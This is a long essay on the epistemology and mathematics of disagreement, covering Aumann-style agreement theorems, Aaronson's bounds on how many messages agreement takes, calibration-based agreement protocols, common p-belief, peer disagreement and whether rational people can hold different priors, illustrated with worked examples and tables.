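The word "publicly" matters because Ann can predict the disagreement only if she keeps the prediction to herself. After her first statement about the cards, an onlooker knows only that the card is between 1 and 6. Bob will say 1/2 on four of those cards and 0 on the other two, so the onlooker expects 1/3 on average, the number Ann just gave. But Ann holds {1,2,3}, so she is sure that Bob will say 1/2. If she told him that she expected his number to be higher than hers, he would realize that she did not hold {4,5,6}, since she would then have expected it to be lower. He would then say 1/3, and her prediction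 would be wrong.

Aaronson describes the quantum-computer case from Alice's point of view. This is not quite right in general, because Alice may know something that can't be inferred from her number. His results about the length of conversations depend only on the onlooker's version.

Hanson's proof uses the same kind of averaging as Aumann's. Ann expects Bob's number to be 1/6 higher than hers if she holds {1,2,3}, and 1/6 lower if she holds {4,5,6}. With a common prior, such expected gaps average to zero over all the cases that are still publicly possible. If both people knew, and knew that they knew, that the expected gap could not be negative, it would therefore have to be zero in every case.

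Unlike Aumann's theorem, Hanson's result applies at any point in a conversation, even if both people are still gathering private evidence. Hanson thought this made the result easier to test on real people, though still "far from easy".

### A test on a record of opinions

One conversation is rarely enough to test whether two people share a prior. In *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors*, Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet (2022) showed how to refute a common prior using only the probabilities two people state. If the two share a prior, a list that takes some statements from one person and the rest from the other, in order, must look like the successive opinions of one person who keeps learning. If one person says 2/3 forever and the other says 1/3 forever, alternating between them gives 2/3, 1/3, 2/3, 1/3 and so on, which never settles down as one learner's opinions should. But Di Tillio and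 colleagues note that any finite part of such a record is consistent with a common prior, so the refutation requires an infinite one.

An observer can judge better from many short exchanges than from one long one, because the theory predicts what should happen on average. Suppose that two engineers, Clara and Dan, discuss six parts in turn. For each part, Dan estimates the probability that it will fail within a year, Clara replies with her own estimate, and Dan speaks again. The table uses invented numbers and gives two versions of Dan's second statement.

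| Part | Dan's opening | Clara's reply | Dan's next statement (stubborn version) | Gap from Clara's reply | Dan's next statement (Bayesian version) | Gap from Clara's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 25% | −35 | 90% | +30 |
| 2 | 10% | 50% | 15% | −35 | 15% | −35 |
| 3 | 30% | 70% | 40% | −30 | 95% | +25 |
| 4 | 40% | 80% | 45% | −35 | 70% | −10 |
| 5 | 20% | 50% | 30% | −20 | 20% | −30 |
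| 6 | 10% | 40% | 15% | −25 | 60% | +20 |
| Average | 22% | 58% | 28% | −30 | 58% | 0 |

Anyone could have predicted that the stubborn Dan would end up well below Clara, and after six parts the gap is 30 percentage points on average. He still looks quite reasonable to most people, because he listens, concedes a little each time, and never contradicts himself. The Bayesian Dan's second statements are the same as Clara's replies on average, although he looks erratic and sometimes jumps past her estimate.

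The stubborn record could still be bad luck. On the first part, Clara has said 60%, so if Dan is honest, his next statement should average 60%. He could then say 25% or less at most 53% of the time, because otherwise his average would be below 60% even if he said 100% the rest of the time. The same calculation gives limits between 36% and 71% for the other five parts. The six limits multiply to about 3%, so two honest Bayesians with a common prior would produce a record this lopsided at most three times in a hundred. With twelve parts like these, the figure would be below one in a thousand.

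The observer has to choose the exchanges without looking at how they turned out. The observer can pick every case in which Clara's reply was higher than Dan's opening, since everybody knew that before Dan spoke again. Picking the cases that people remember as arguments would bias the sample, because those tend to be the ones in which Dan did not change his opinion. If one person stops talking, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis suggest treating the silence as a repetition of that person's last opinion.

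A failed test means that at least one of its assumptions is wrong, but it doesn't identify which one, so it can't distinguish lying from error or Clara's fault from Dan's. Dan may be sticking to his first impression, or he may now believe 60% and be hiding it. The two may have different priors. Or Clara may be at fault. If she exaggerates every risk and Dan has learned to discount what she says, he will report exactly the same numbers.

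Passing the test does not prove honesty either. If Dan repeats Clara's number every time because he wants to go home, the gap is always zero.

To find out who is at fault, the observer needs to know which parts failed. Clara's replies imply that about 3.5 of the six will fail, and the stubborn Dan's second statements imply about 1.7. Two or three failures would be weak evidence about either of them, so the observer would want results from many more parts. Researchers have also used the martingale property to build a test for language models called the Martingale Score.

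### How many messages honest people need

Lack of time is unlikely to explain why two honest people with a common prior go on disagreeing. *The Communication Cost of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2004) gives a short proof that they need at most on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof tracks the opinion of an onlooker who shares the prior and hears every message. By the martingale property, the expected change in the onlooker's probability is zero at each message, so the probability behaves like a random walk between 0 and 1. While the two speakers are still far apart, each message moves it by a sizeable amount. A random walk with steps of size ε usually reaches one end of the range after about 1/ε² steps. The onlooker is then almost certain of the answer, which can happen only if the speakers nearly agree.

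To make this exact, Aaronson keeps track of the square of the onlooker's probability. If a message changes the probability from p to p + Δ, its square becomes

(p + Δ)² = p² + 2pΔ + Δ².

Since Δ averages zero, the middle term does too, and the expected square grows by the average of Δ². That average is more than δε² as long as the speakers have more than a δ chance of being more than ε apart. The square of a probability cannot exceed 1, so they cannot keep having that chance for more than 1/(δε²) messages.

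| How close the two should come | Probability of coming that close | Messages needed at most |
|---|---|---|
| Within 25 percentage points | 75% | 64 |
| Within 10 percentage points | 90% | 1,000 |
| Within 5 percentage points | 95% | 8,000 |
| Within 1 percentage point | 99% | 1,000,000 |

The first row is the most striking. Its sixty-four messages would take about an hour at one a minute. Aaronson remarks that the world would be very different if an hour's conversation could bring any two people this close on how much global warming will raise the sea.

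Instead of exact probabilities, people can simply say whether their estimates are high, low or about the same compared with what an onlooker would now think. The number of messages still grows as 1/(δε²), although Aaronson's proof allows for about 3,000 times as many, a factor he did not try to reduce. The result also extends to larger groups whose members talk only to their neighbours, provided that information can eventually pass from anyone to anyone else.

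Most questions should take far less time than the table suggests. Aaronson says that for ordinary questions the number of steps usually grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so aiming to agree within one percentage point instead of ten would make the conversation roughly twice as long, not a hundred times as long. To find a question that needs almost 1/ε² messages, he had to design one in which every message settles one disagreement and creates another. Even then, the two people could reach agreement in two messages if they communicated in a different way.

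The probabilities in the table, however, are averages over everything that the two people thought possible when they started. If the truth is something that both thought extremely unlikely, their conversation may last much longer. An observer of a single dispute can't rule out that it is one of these cases.

### Whether limited brainpower is an excuse

Aaronson's bound assumes unlimited computing power, and a thousand messages are no help to people who cannot work out what to say next.

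In *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, Hanson (2003) proved the theorem about Bayesian wannabes that Cowen and Hanson relied on. Aaronson pointed out that the theorem does not give such people a way to reach agreement, and he tried to find one.

He assumes that Alice and Bob can work out the answer to their question in any fully described situation, and that they can imagine random situations that fit what either of them might know. Before the conversation, Alice imagines many things that Bob might know. For each one, she imagines many things that Bob might think she knows, and she adds another layer for every message they plan to exchange. When a message arrives, she gives less weight to the imagined situations in which Bob would have been unlikely to send it. Both also add a little random noise to the numbers they state, so small errors in their estimates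 barely affect what they say. Even someone with unlimited computing power could then hardly distinguish their conversation from one between perfect Bayesians.

The number of steps in this procedure does not depend on how much Alice and Bob know. But each new layer multiplies the number of situations to imagine, and the total grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For agreement within ten percentage points with 90% probability, 1/(δ³ε⁶) is a billion, and the number of steps is exponential in that. Even a 50% chance of coming within 50 points of each other would require more than 2^36,864 steps, a number with over 11,000 digits.

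Aaronson admits that this procedure is impractical but expects that someone could improve it a good deal. It needs so much computation partly because he assumes Alice has no skill at imagining only situations that fit the conversation so far, a skill real people may have learned from earlier conversations. The improvement is plausible, but it is still only a hope, and honest people may well fail to infer everything they could from each other's statements.

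People may not need to reason perfectly to reach agreement. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces perfect reasoning with a much weaker requirement. In its example, a doctor and a predictive model consider a new patient every day. The doctor can feel how the patient reacts to touch, while the model has learned from far more patients than the doctor has seen. They take turns giving predictions until these are within ε of each other, and later find out what happened to the patient.

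The requirement is a form of *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. On the days when the model's estimate was 60% and the doctor replied with 30% in the same round, the outcome must have occurred 30% of the time. The doctor is calibrated if this match holds for every pair of numbers. The model must meet the same standard when it responds to the doctor. Neither needs a prior, let alone a common one, and neither has to reason about what the other might know.

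Collina and colleagues prove that if both parties meet this standard over enough days, their predictions come within ε of each other after at most 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. This matches Aaronson's bound. The final predictions also have a smaller average squared error than either party's first predictions, and the improvement is larger when the conversation is longer. If the doctor only names the treatment she thinks best each time, the two need at most 1/(δε) rounds to agree on what to do, where ε is now the loss they will tolerate from choosing a slightly worse treatment. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the maximum is 100 rounds instead of 1,000.

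Limited brainpower is therefore a weaker excuse when people repeatedly face similar questions and learn the answers. If the doctor and the model keep disagreeing over hundreds of patients, at least one of them is failing a standard that doesn't require superhuman reasoning, and we can use the patients' records to find out which. Limited brainpower is still a good excuse when a dispute happens only once or nobody will ever learn the answer.

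### How long a disagreement must last to count as evidence

Lack of time to talk may still explain a disagreement that an observer sees, although Aaronson concluded that there must always be another reason. Under his bound, two honest people can remain more than 25 percentage points apart throughout 64 messages up to a quarter of the time. Reducing that to 5% of the time requires 320 messages. Repeating a statement without reconsidering it does not count as a new message, so two people who argue all afternoon may have exchanged only two. Few arguments contain anything like 320.

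Twelve exchanges like Clara and Dan's contain only 36 statements but would be much stronger evidence than one argument of 320 statements. An observer should therefore pay less attention to how long the two sides have argued than to whether she can keep predicting, from what everybody has heard, which way the next opinion will differ from the last. If she can do this on many questions, lack of time is no longer a good explanation for the disagreement. If she has only one dispute to go on, she should ask both sides to lay out their evidence and reconsider before she concludes anything from their failure to agree.

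### Agreement is not accuracy

Asking for evidence is a good idea even when the two sides agree, because they may not have learned what their combined evidence shows, as in Liang's four-state example. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and Ann sees one and Bob the other. Each then states the probability that the coins match. Whatever they see, both say 1/2, and repeating their estimates never changes them. They would pass any test for predictable disagreement, but they would know the answer at once if each told the other "heads" or "tails".

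The example depends on the coins being exactly fair. If each coin lands heads 51% of the time, Ann will say 51% when she has seen heads and 49% when she has seen tails. Bob can work out what she saw and compare it with his own coin. This is why Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis called such cases rare. In practice, though, Ann would probably say "about even" either way, and Bob would not learn which side she saw. A judge whose two experts agree that the chances are even should still ask each what they saw.

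## Checking whether each party has reason to doubt the other

Suppose Clara and Dan have discussed one part after another, and anyone can predict that Dan's estimate will end up below Clara's. Even though they have had plenty of time, both may still be honest and rational. If Dan has reason to doubt that Clara reasons well or says what she thinks, he learns less from her estimates than he otherwise would, and he is right not to adopt them. An observer should therefore find out how much each doubts the other, and whether that doubt is large enough to explain the gap.

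### What Aumann's proof takes for granted

The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015), picked out four assumptions that Aumann's proof needs but that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. It must be common knowledge:

1. which prior the two people share;
2. that both update by Bayes' rule;
3. that whenever either of them knows something, she knows that she knows it;
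4. that neither of them takes a falsehood for evidence.

Each of these things can be true without being common knowledge. The difference is easy to miss in the mathematical models, because whatever holds in every state of a model is automatically common knowledge among the people in it. Lederman instead marks one state as the actual one and requires people to reason well only in that state. He gives examples in which two people share a prior, reason correctly, and have common knowledge of each other's opinions, but still disagree.

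In one of them, someone rolls a fair die, and Arnheim and Diotima each give the probability that the number is 1 or 6. Arnheim learns only whether it is in {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, so he says 1/3 either way. Diotima learns only whether it is in {1,2} or {3,4,5,6}. If she learns that it is in {1,2}, she correctly says 1/2. If she learned that it was in {3,4,5,6}, the right answer would be 1/4, but she would irrationally favour the 6 and say 1/2 again.

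The number is a 1, so Diotima makes no mistake. But Arnheim can't rule out a 3, and if it were a 3 she would be saying 1/2 in error. Since she would say 1/2 whatever the number was, he learns nothing from hearing it and should stay at 1/3. She learns nothing from his answer either. They could repeat these numbers forever without either being at fault. If it had been common knowledge that Diotima always reasons correctly, Arnheim would have learned from her answer that the number was a 1 or a 2, and he would have moved to 1/2. He would also move to 1/2 if she told him what she had learned instead of what she had concluded, provided he believed her.

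Doubt about whether two people share a prior can have the same effect, even when neither of them has that doubt. Suppose Evens and Odds want to know whether the roll of a die is even. Evens learns whether it is in {1,2}, {3,4} or {5,6}, and always gives the probability as 1/2. Odds learns whether it is in {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}. On a low roll he considers the die fair and says 1/3. On a high roll he would think a 5 four times as likely as any other number, and would again say 1/3. The roll is a 1, so both consider the die fair, and both know that they do. But Odds thinks the roll may be a 3. If it were, Evens could not rule out a 4, and on a 4 Odds would not have considered the die fair. So Odds can't be sure Evens knows that they share a prior, and this is enough for their disagreement to persist. In another example, two people have common knowledge that they share a prior but not of which prior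 it is, and their opinions stay at 2/3 and 1/2. Lederman thinks that reasonable people can be in this position, because the right prior may depend on facts they don't know, such as the laws of physics.

The assumption about knowing what one knows matters too. A die roll selects one of six rectangles, of which four are at the extremes of the range and two are in the middle. Clarisse sees the rectangle from a distance and can't detect differences of less than 0.6 centimetres. Whichever rectangle it is, half of those she can't rule out are extreme, so she says the probability that it is extreme is 1/2. Walter sees nothing and says 2/3. Clarisse can rule out four rectangles when the actual one is extreme but only two when it is in the middle, so if she knew exactly which ones she had ruled out, she could work out which kind she was looking at. In a longer version, Clarisse sometimes learns from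 a card that the rectangle is one of two, and she then knows exactly what she knows. Walter can't tell when this has happened, so they still disagree.

Lederman suggests that the most intuitive example may be the one about false evidence. Someone called Yes is certain of a claim that happens to be true, and someone called Maybe has no evidence about it. Yes believes nothing false, but Maybe is right not to be impressed by Yes's certainty, because Yes would be certain even if the claim were false.

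Lederman concludes that public disagreement between rational people doesn't prove that their priors differ. This is correct, and it weakens Cowen and Hanson's argument from disagreement to different priors. But a possible explanation for a disagreement may not account for its full size. For example, Diotima and Arnheim are only 17 percentage points apart, even though Arnheim thinks there is a one-in-three chance that she has made a mistake.

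### How much disagreement a small doubt can excuse

An observer can use a result that Pacuit and Yang restate to work out how much disagreement a given amount of doubt allows. If two people have a common prior and their opinions are *common p-belief*, those opinions can differ by at most 1 − *p*. Common *p*-belief means that each person is at least *p* sure what the two opinions are, at least *p* sure that the other is this sure too, and so on without end. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet's original limit, from 1989, was 2(1 − *p*), and Neeman (1996) halved it in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*. At *p* = 0.95, this lowered the limit from 10 percentage points to 5.

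The proof is a looser version of Aumann's. Ann's region is the set of states in which she is at least 95% sure that they are in the situation where their opinions are as stated. Bob's region is defined the same way. Ann's opinion is the same throughout her region, so it equals the event's probability within the region, and likewise for Bob. At least 95% of each region lies in the part they share. If the event has a probability of 60% in the shared part, Ann's opinion must be at least 0.95 × 60% = 57%, which is her opinion if the event never happens in the rest of her region. It can be at most 57% + 5% = 62%, if the event always happens there. The same limits apply to Bob, so the two opinions are at most 5 points apart.

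Neeman also gives an example that reaches the limit. At *p* = 0.95, it amounts to drawing one card from 21, of which 19 are white, one is red and one is blue. Ann learns whether the card is blue, and Bob learns whether it is red. The card is white, and they are asked how likely it is that the card isn't blue. Ann is certain that it isn't. Bob knows only that it isn't red, so he says 19/20, or 95%. Each of them is exactly 95% sure that the card is white, so Ann is 95% sure that Bob's answer is 95%, and Bob is 95% sure that Ann is certain.

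If Ann says she is certain, Bob will move to 100% too, unless he doubts her. Neeman's reasoning also applies to such doubts. Suppose it is common *p*-belief that two people reason correctly from the same prior, have only true evidence, know what they know, and mean what they say. Their stated opinions can then differ by at most 1 − *p*. Diotima and Arnheim have *p* = 2/3, so they could have been up to 33 points apart. Yes and Maybe reach the limit. If Maybe gives the claim a probability of 95%, Maybe sees a 5% chance that Yes is certain of a falsehood, and the gap between them is 5 points.

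An observer can use these limits to check whether mutual doubt could excuse a disagreement. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives a useful quantum computer a 5% chance and Alice gives it 90%. Mutual doubt could explain this 85-point gap only if *p* were at most 0.15. At least one of them would need strong doubts about the other, about whether the other trusts them, or further along this chain. If Bob says that he considers Alice honest and competent, and that he is confident she thinks the same of him, he has given up most of this excuse.

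Small doubts can build up along the chain, however, so it isn't enough for each to be 95% sure that the other is rational. *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman's dissertation, discusses a story about two generals who must attack together but can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy's camp. However many messages arrive, the last sender never knows whether his own did, so the plan never becomes common knowledge. Lederman points out that it would be absurd for the generals to tell their king that they still weren't ready to attack after seventeen messages. It would be just as strange to excuse a large disagreement by saying that the two sides lacked common knowledge in the strict sense.

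*Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) supports this comparison mathematically by showing that a weaker condition than common p-belief is enough to keep opinions close together. The condition requires a situation that each person can recognize. When either recognizes it, there must be a probability of at least *p* that the other does too, and also a probability of at least *p* that they hold the two opinions in question. Doubts further up the chain then don't matter, and the opinions differ by at most 2(1 − *p*). Two colleagues who have just told each other their estimates across a table are usually in such a situation. Morris applies the same idea to trade between people who might be irrational. If their rationality meets the weaker condition with a high enough *p*, even a small cost of trading will stop them from betting against each other.

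If the condition fails, larger disagreements become possible. Morris proved that whenever it fails at a given *p*, there is some question on which the two people's estimates differ by at least (1 − *p*)/2, on a scale from 0 to 1. This minimum is only 2.5 percentage points if the condition fails at 0.95, but 40 points if it fails even at 0.2. Small doubts can therefore justify only small disagreements when the two people can be fairly sure they are in the same situation. Large disagreements require either large doubts or a real lack of contact.

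People rarely know each other's exact probabilities, but an observer can also apply these results to rough statements. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) proves that if two people have a common prior and it is common knowledge that their opinions lie within certain ranges, those ranges must overlap. So if Clara and Dan have a common prior, it can't be common knowledge that she thinks failure "likely, say 60% to 80%" and he thinks it "unlikely, say 20% to 40%". If the ranges are only nearly common knowledge, they must still contain numbers close to each other. The paper also extends these results to people who communicate through noisy messages, so an occasional misunderstanding can't explain a large gap either.

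All these limits assume a common prior. They also show only how much doubt a disagreement would require, not how much is reasonable.

### When someone just as good disagrees

Philosophers have studied that question using cases where neither party seems to have any reason to doubt the other. An *epistemic peer* is someone who, as far as one can tell, has equally good evidence on a question and is equally likely to judge it correctly. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines being one of five people at dinner who agree to add a 20% tip and split the bill equally. He works out in his head that each owes $43, while a friend gets $45. The two have often done this before, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is more tired or has drunk more wine. Christensen thinks he should now give the two answers roughly equal credence.

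Christensen's answer changes if the friend comes up with $450, which is more than the whole bill. He thinks that he can then keep almost all of his confidence. But he also gives an example in which being nearly certain does not justify standing firm. A friend has one of a million lottery tickets, and finding out whether it has won requires adding three six-digit numbers printed on it. He adds them and finds that the ticket has lost, as he was nearly certain it would. She adds them and says that it has won. Unless she is joking, he should become far less confident, because at least one of them has made a mistake in adding and it could as easily be him.

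In the $450 case, he doesn't have to doubt himself because he has checked the answer more reliably than by mental arithmetic and has no reason to think that his friend has done the same. If she replied that she had checked it against the total, he would have to wonder whether he had misread the bill.

Views on which people should move towards a disagreeing peer's opinion are called *conciliatory*, and views on which they may often keep their own are called *steadfast*. Besides Christensen, the best-known defenders of conciliation include the philosophers Richard Feldman, who treats belief as all or nothing, and Adam Elga, whose *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) named the *equal weight view*, on which a peer's opinion should count for as much as one's own. Conciliation doesn't always mean averaging the two opinions. Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*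 (2011) gives the example of someone who is 92% confident after allowing for the chance of having made a mistake, and then learns that a peer is 91% confident. The peer's opinion makes a mistake less likely, so the person should become more than 92% confident rather than drop to 91.5%.

The main argument for conciliation rests on a principle called *Independence*. Under this principle, people deciding how far to trust someone's opinion on a question should set aside their own reasoning about that question. Otherwise Clara could reason that the part will fail, so Dan is wrong to deny it and she can ignore him. A layman could dismiss any number of experts in the same way. Independence still allows people to doubt an opponent on other grounds. For example, a person's confidence that she is the messiah is good evidence that she is unwell, and parents are known to overrate their children's violin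 playing. Elga gives the example of a man who expects that by midnight he will be drunk and confident that he can drive. He doesn't have to defer to that later judgement, because being drunk is a reason to distrust it whether or not he could drive safely.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly objected that the disagreement itself can be a reason to trust a peer less. If the evidence supports Clara's answer and Dan has missed this, he has done worse than usual on this occasion. Christensen agrees that the disagreement is evidence against Dan, but says it is equally evidence against Clara. If two watches of the same make have both kept good time, and one shows 4:10 and the other 4:20, the owner of the first has no reason to favour it just because he is wearing it. Christensen also suggests asking two weather forecasters with equally good records, in advance, which of them would be more likely to be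 wrong if one said 55% and the other 45%. Both should answer that neither would be. They already know that each will have a persuasive argument in mind when they disagree, so having one is no reason to change that answer.

An observer can ask Clara and Dan each to write down, before they compare their estimates of the next part, how likely the other is to be right if they differ. If Dan writes that they are equally likely to be right and then dismisses her estimate when he hears it, he has no independent reason for doing so. He may be favouring himself without evidence, as Cowen and Hanson think most people do.

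### Whether the original evidence still counts

Kelly has another objection, which is harder to answer. Two peers, called Right and Wrong, consider the same evidence, which supports a probability of 20%. Right says 20% and Wrong says 80%. On the equal weight view, it seems that both should move to 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that both should move equally far when only Wrong misjudged the evidence. In a second example, the evidence again supports 20%, but Wrong says 70% and Wronger says 90%. They compromise on 80%, and it would be odd to call this rational just because they took each other's opinions into account. Kelly complains that what people happen to think has swamped the evidence they started with.

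Christensen replies that conciliation is the right response to one piece of evidence, the fact that a peer disagrees, but it can't undo other mistakes. Wrong still has reason to move further, because the original evidence supports 20% regardless of Wronger's opinion. Right has reacted correctly both to the evidence and to misleading news about what a peer thinks, so being misled doesn't make Right irrational.

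A third person who knew the evidence and both opinions should end up below 50%, as Kelly thinks Right should. Christensen explains why Right should still go all the way to 50% by imagining a drug that makes people bad at algebra without their noticing. If there is a 50% chance that he has taken it, he should be much less sure of his answer to an algebra problem, but nobody else needs to doubt theirs. In the same way, Right can't use the fact that she reached 20% as a check on her own reasoning, although a bystander can.

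This reply shows that conciliation doesn't throw the original evidence away, but it doesn't settle whether Right must move as far as 50%. That depends on how much learning that one may have reasoned badly should change one's opinion about the part or the weather. *More Hope for Conciliationism* argues that this more general question is still open, but that the conciliatory view likely follows if learning this should change one's opinion at all.

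The views differ on whom to blame if Right and Wrong hear each other out and both refuse to move.

| View | Right, who stays at 20% | Wrong, who stays at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Conciliatory | At fault for ignoring a peer | At fault for ignoring a peer and for misjudging the evidence |
| Steadfast | Not at fault | At fault for misjudging the evidence |
| Either view, if each had independent grounds to doubt the other | Not at fault | At fault for misjudging the evidence |

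Kelly's own position lies between the first two rows, since he thinks Right should move somewhat. Neither side is at fault in a case like Diotima and Arnheim's, where they have different evidence and both have judged it correctly. The same would be true if one body of evidence could support several opinions, because then Wrong would not have made a mistake.

An observer can reach a verdict more easily on the conciliatory view than on the steadfast view. On the conciliatory view, once she has established that the parties consider each other peers, she can fault both for refusing to adjust their opinions. On the steadfast view, she has to judge the evidence about the part and decide who read it correctly. If she called in two experts because she couldn't judge that evidence herself, she can at least ask whether each accepts the other as a peer and, if not, whether the reason has anything to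 do with the present dispute.

### When a statement carries no information

There are also sources that nobody should treat as peers. Hanson once imagined finding a rock painted with a message that whoever reads it should commit suicide. The reader disagrees with the message, and the message will never change, but this doesn't violate any theorem because a rock has no beliefs that depend on the facts. The words might be evidence about whoever painted them, but the fact that they stay the same after the reader objects is not evidence of anything.

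Davis uses the example of a *suicide rock* to warn against giving way to people just because they don't give way themselves. In a game devised by Hal Finney, two players each get a private hint about how a coin landed. The hints vary in quality, and each player knows only the quality of his own. The players state their guesses round after round, and a player who sticks to "heads" after hearing the other say "tails" probably has a good hint. It would be absurd to draw that conclusion about the suicide rock, which is just a rock with an H painted on it. Davis argues that some people are more like the rock than they seem. They may produce arguments and use the vocabulary of open-minded debate, but their persistence is evidence only if they would have said something different had the facts been different.

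This is a matter of degree. Suppose Clara thinks there is a 50% chance that a part will fail, and a colleague tells her that it will. If he gives this warning about every part that fails and one in ten of those that don't, then by Bayes' rule she should raise her estimate to 91%. If he gives it about every part that fails and nine in ten of those that don't, she should raise it only to 53%. In the second case she can disagree with him almost completely, however sincere he is and however often he repeats himself. Diotima's "1/2" was an extreme case. She would have said it whatever the number was, so Arnheim was right to ignore it, even though she was not being stubborn.

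The argument is easy to abuse, since anyone can call an opponent a rock. Davis accepts that Dan can use it too, and may conclude that Clara isn't responding to evidence if his best arguments don't move her. Under Independence, Clara can't call Dan a rock merely because he has rejected her view of this part. She needs other evidence, such as a record of what he said about other parts and what happened to them. If he warned about sound parts as often as faulty ones, a bystander would have the same reason as Clara to discount his opinion.

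## Checking whether the parties started from different assumptions

Clara and Dan may trust each other completely, share everything they know, and still disagree because their priors differ. An observer has to find out whether this is the case. The observer also has to ask whether different priors would excuse them, because theorists dispute whether rational people can have different priors.

### How different priors produce different conclusions

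Suppose Clara and Dan want to know whether a new type of part has a design flaw. Clara starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it does, and Dan a 10% chance, though neither has any particular evidence. They then stress-test some samples. Both accept that a sample has an 80% chance of cracking if the design is flawed and a 20% chance if it is sound.

Their opinions are easiest to follow as *odds*, the probability that the design is flawed divided by the probability that it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each crack multiplies a person's odds by 80/20, or 4. Clara's odds start at 1 and Dan's at 1/9.

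| Samples cracked | Clara | Dan | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 40 |
| 1 | 80% | 31% | 49 |
| 2 | 94% | 64% | 30 |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 11 |

Both update correctly at every step, yet the first crack moves them further apart because it raises Clara's estimate by 30 points and Dan's by only 21. Dan's odds stay at one-ninth of Clara's however many samples crack, but the gap between their estimates shrinks as both approach certainty.

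A more extreme prior takes more evidence to overcome. If Dan had started at one in a million, he would have needed ten cracks in a row to get just past 50%. *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* uses priors like this to explain why many Americans still thought the 2020 presidential election was rigged after courts had thrown out one lawsuit after another. They may have applied Bayes' rule correctly to a strongly skewed prior, but that wouldn't show that the prior was reasonable.

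### Whether rational people can have different priors

Harsanyi thought that rational people with the same information could not have different priors, and Aumann observed that much of the work on reconciling experts' estimates seems to assume this. In the Delphi technique, for example, experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing what the others think. This makes sense if experts gain information from each other's estimates, but not if they disagree only because they started with different priors.

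Other economists saw no reason to require common priors. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asked why economists accept that people have their own utilities (numbers that represent how much they want each outcome) but not their own probabilities. Leonard Savage's decision theory derives both separately for each person, so it gives no reason to treat the two differently.

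Faruk Gul questioned whether the assumption of a common prior has any meaning. No real person has ever had a prior and no information. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), Gul argued that the prior may be only a mathematical device for describing what people now believe about the world and about one another. In that case, the prior stage is meaningless, and so is requiring people to agree at that stage. If the prior is instead supposed to be a real earlier state of belief, Gul considered the approach distinctly non-Bayesian and the common prior still problematic.

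An example in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024), recast here with cards, shows that present beliefs may reveal little about priors. Someone draws one of five cards. Ann initially gives cards 1, 2 and 3 a probability of 1/6 each and cards 4 and 5 a probability of 1/4 each, while Bob gives every card 1/5. Ann then learns whether the card is in {1,2,3} or {4,5}, and Bob learns whether it is in {1,2} or {3,4,5}. Each now considers the cards that remain possible equally likely, exactly as if both had started from Bob's prior, so the difference in their priors has no effect on what they believe afterwards.

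*How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) addresses this worry by stating versions of the assumption that need no earlier stage. In work of this kind, a common prior amounts to a limit on present disagreement, which is that it can't be common knowledge that one person expects some quantity to be above zero and the other expects it to be below zero. For example, it can't be common knowledge between Ann and Bob that each expects to gain from a bet with the other. This explains what the assumption means, but not why rational people should satisfy it.

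Some philosophers hold that a body of evidence supports exactly one opinion on a given question, so two people who have the same evidence and disagree can't both be rational. This strict view is often called *uniqueness*. Others hold the permissive view that both can be rational. For example, one scientist may give more weight to a theory's simplicity and another to how closely it fits the data, and it is hard to say what the single correct balance would be.

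The usual objection to the permissive view is that it makes opinions arbitrary. If Dan thinks the evidence would equally have allowed him to agree with Clara, it is unclear why he should trust the opinion he happens to have. Permissivists such as Miriam Schoenfield reply that Dan judges by his own standards, which he considers reliable. By those standards Clara is probably wrong, so he doesn't regard the two opinions as equally likely to be true.

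That reply is less comfortable when Dan knows how he acquired his standards. *Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) retells how the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school in 1961. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements that depend on how the world is, while most at Harvard rejected it. Cohen had no opinion, but could predict that he would accept the distinction if he went to Oxford. His choice of university was not evidence for or against it. The permissive view allows that Oxford and Harvard graduates may both be rational, but it offers little help to someone who learns that he would have held the opposite opinion if he had gone elsewhere.

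### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

Hanson's *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) bases an argument for common priors on this kind of discomfort. Hanson asks only that a person's prior fit her own beliefs about how she came to have it. He doesn't assume that evidence fixes a single opinion. If someone learned that an experimenter had altered her brain to make her believe that fleas sing, for instance, she might well think it irrational to go on believing it.

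In the standard theory, everyone is certain of everyone's prior, so nobody can reason about where priors come from. Hanson therefore imagines each person before she knows which priors she and others will receive. Her probabilities at that stage, called her *pre-prior*, cover both ordinary facts, such as whether a part is flawed, and which person gets which prior.

His requirement of *pre-rationality* is that her prior equal her pre-prior updated on the news of who received which prior. In symbols, if *q* is person *i*'s pre-prior and the priors handed out are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then for every event *E*

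*q*(*E* | *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) = *p*ᵢ(*E*).

Hanson's example has two astronomers with the same data who disagree about whether the universe is open and infinite or closed and finite. Call them Nora and Omar, and say that Nora's prior gives an open universe 70% and Omar's gives it 30%. To keep the numbers simple, suppose the only alternative was that nature had swapped their priors, and that Nora's pre-prior gives each arrangement a probability of 1/2. If she is pre-rational, her pre-prior must look like this:

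| Priors handed out | Universe open | Universe closed |
|---|---|---|
| Nora 70%, Omar 30% | 35% | 15% |
| Nora 30%, Omar 70% | 15% | 35% |

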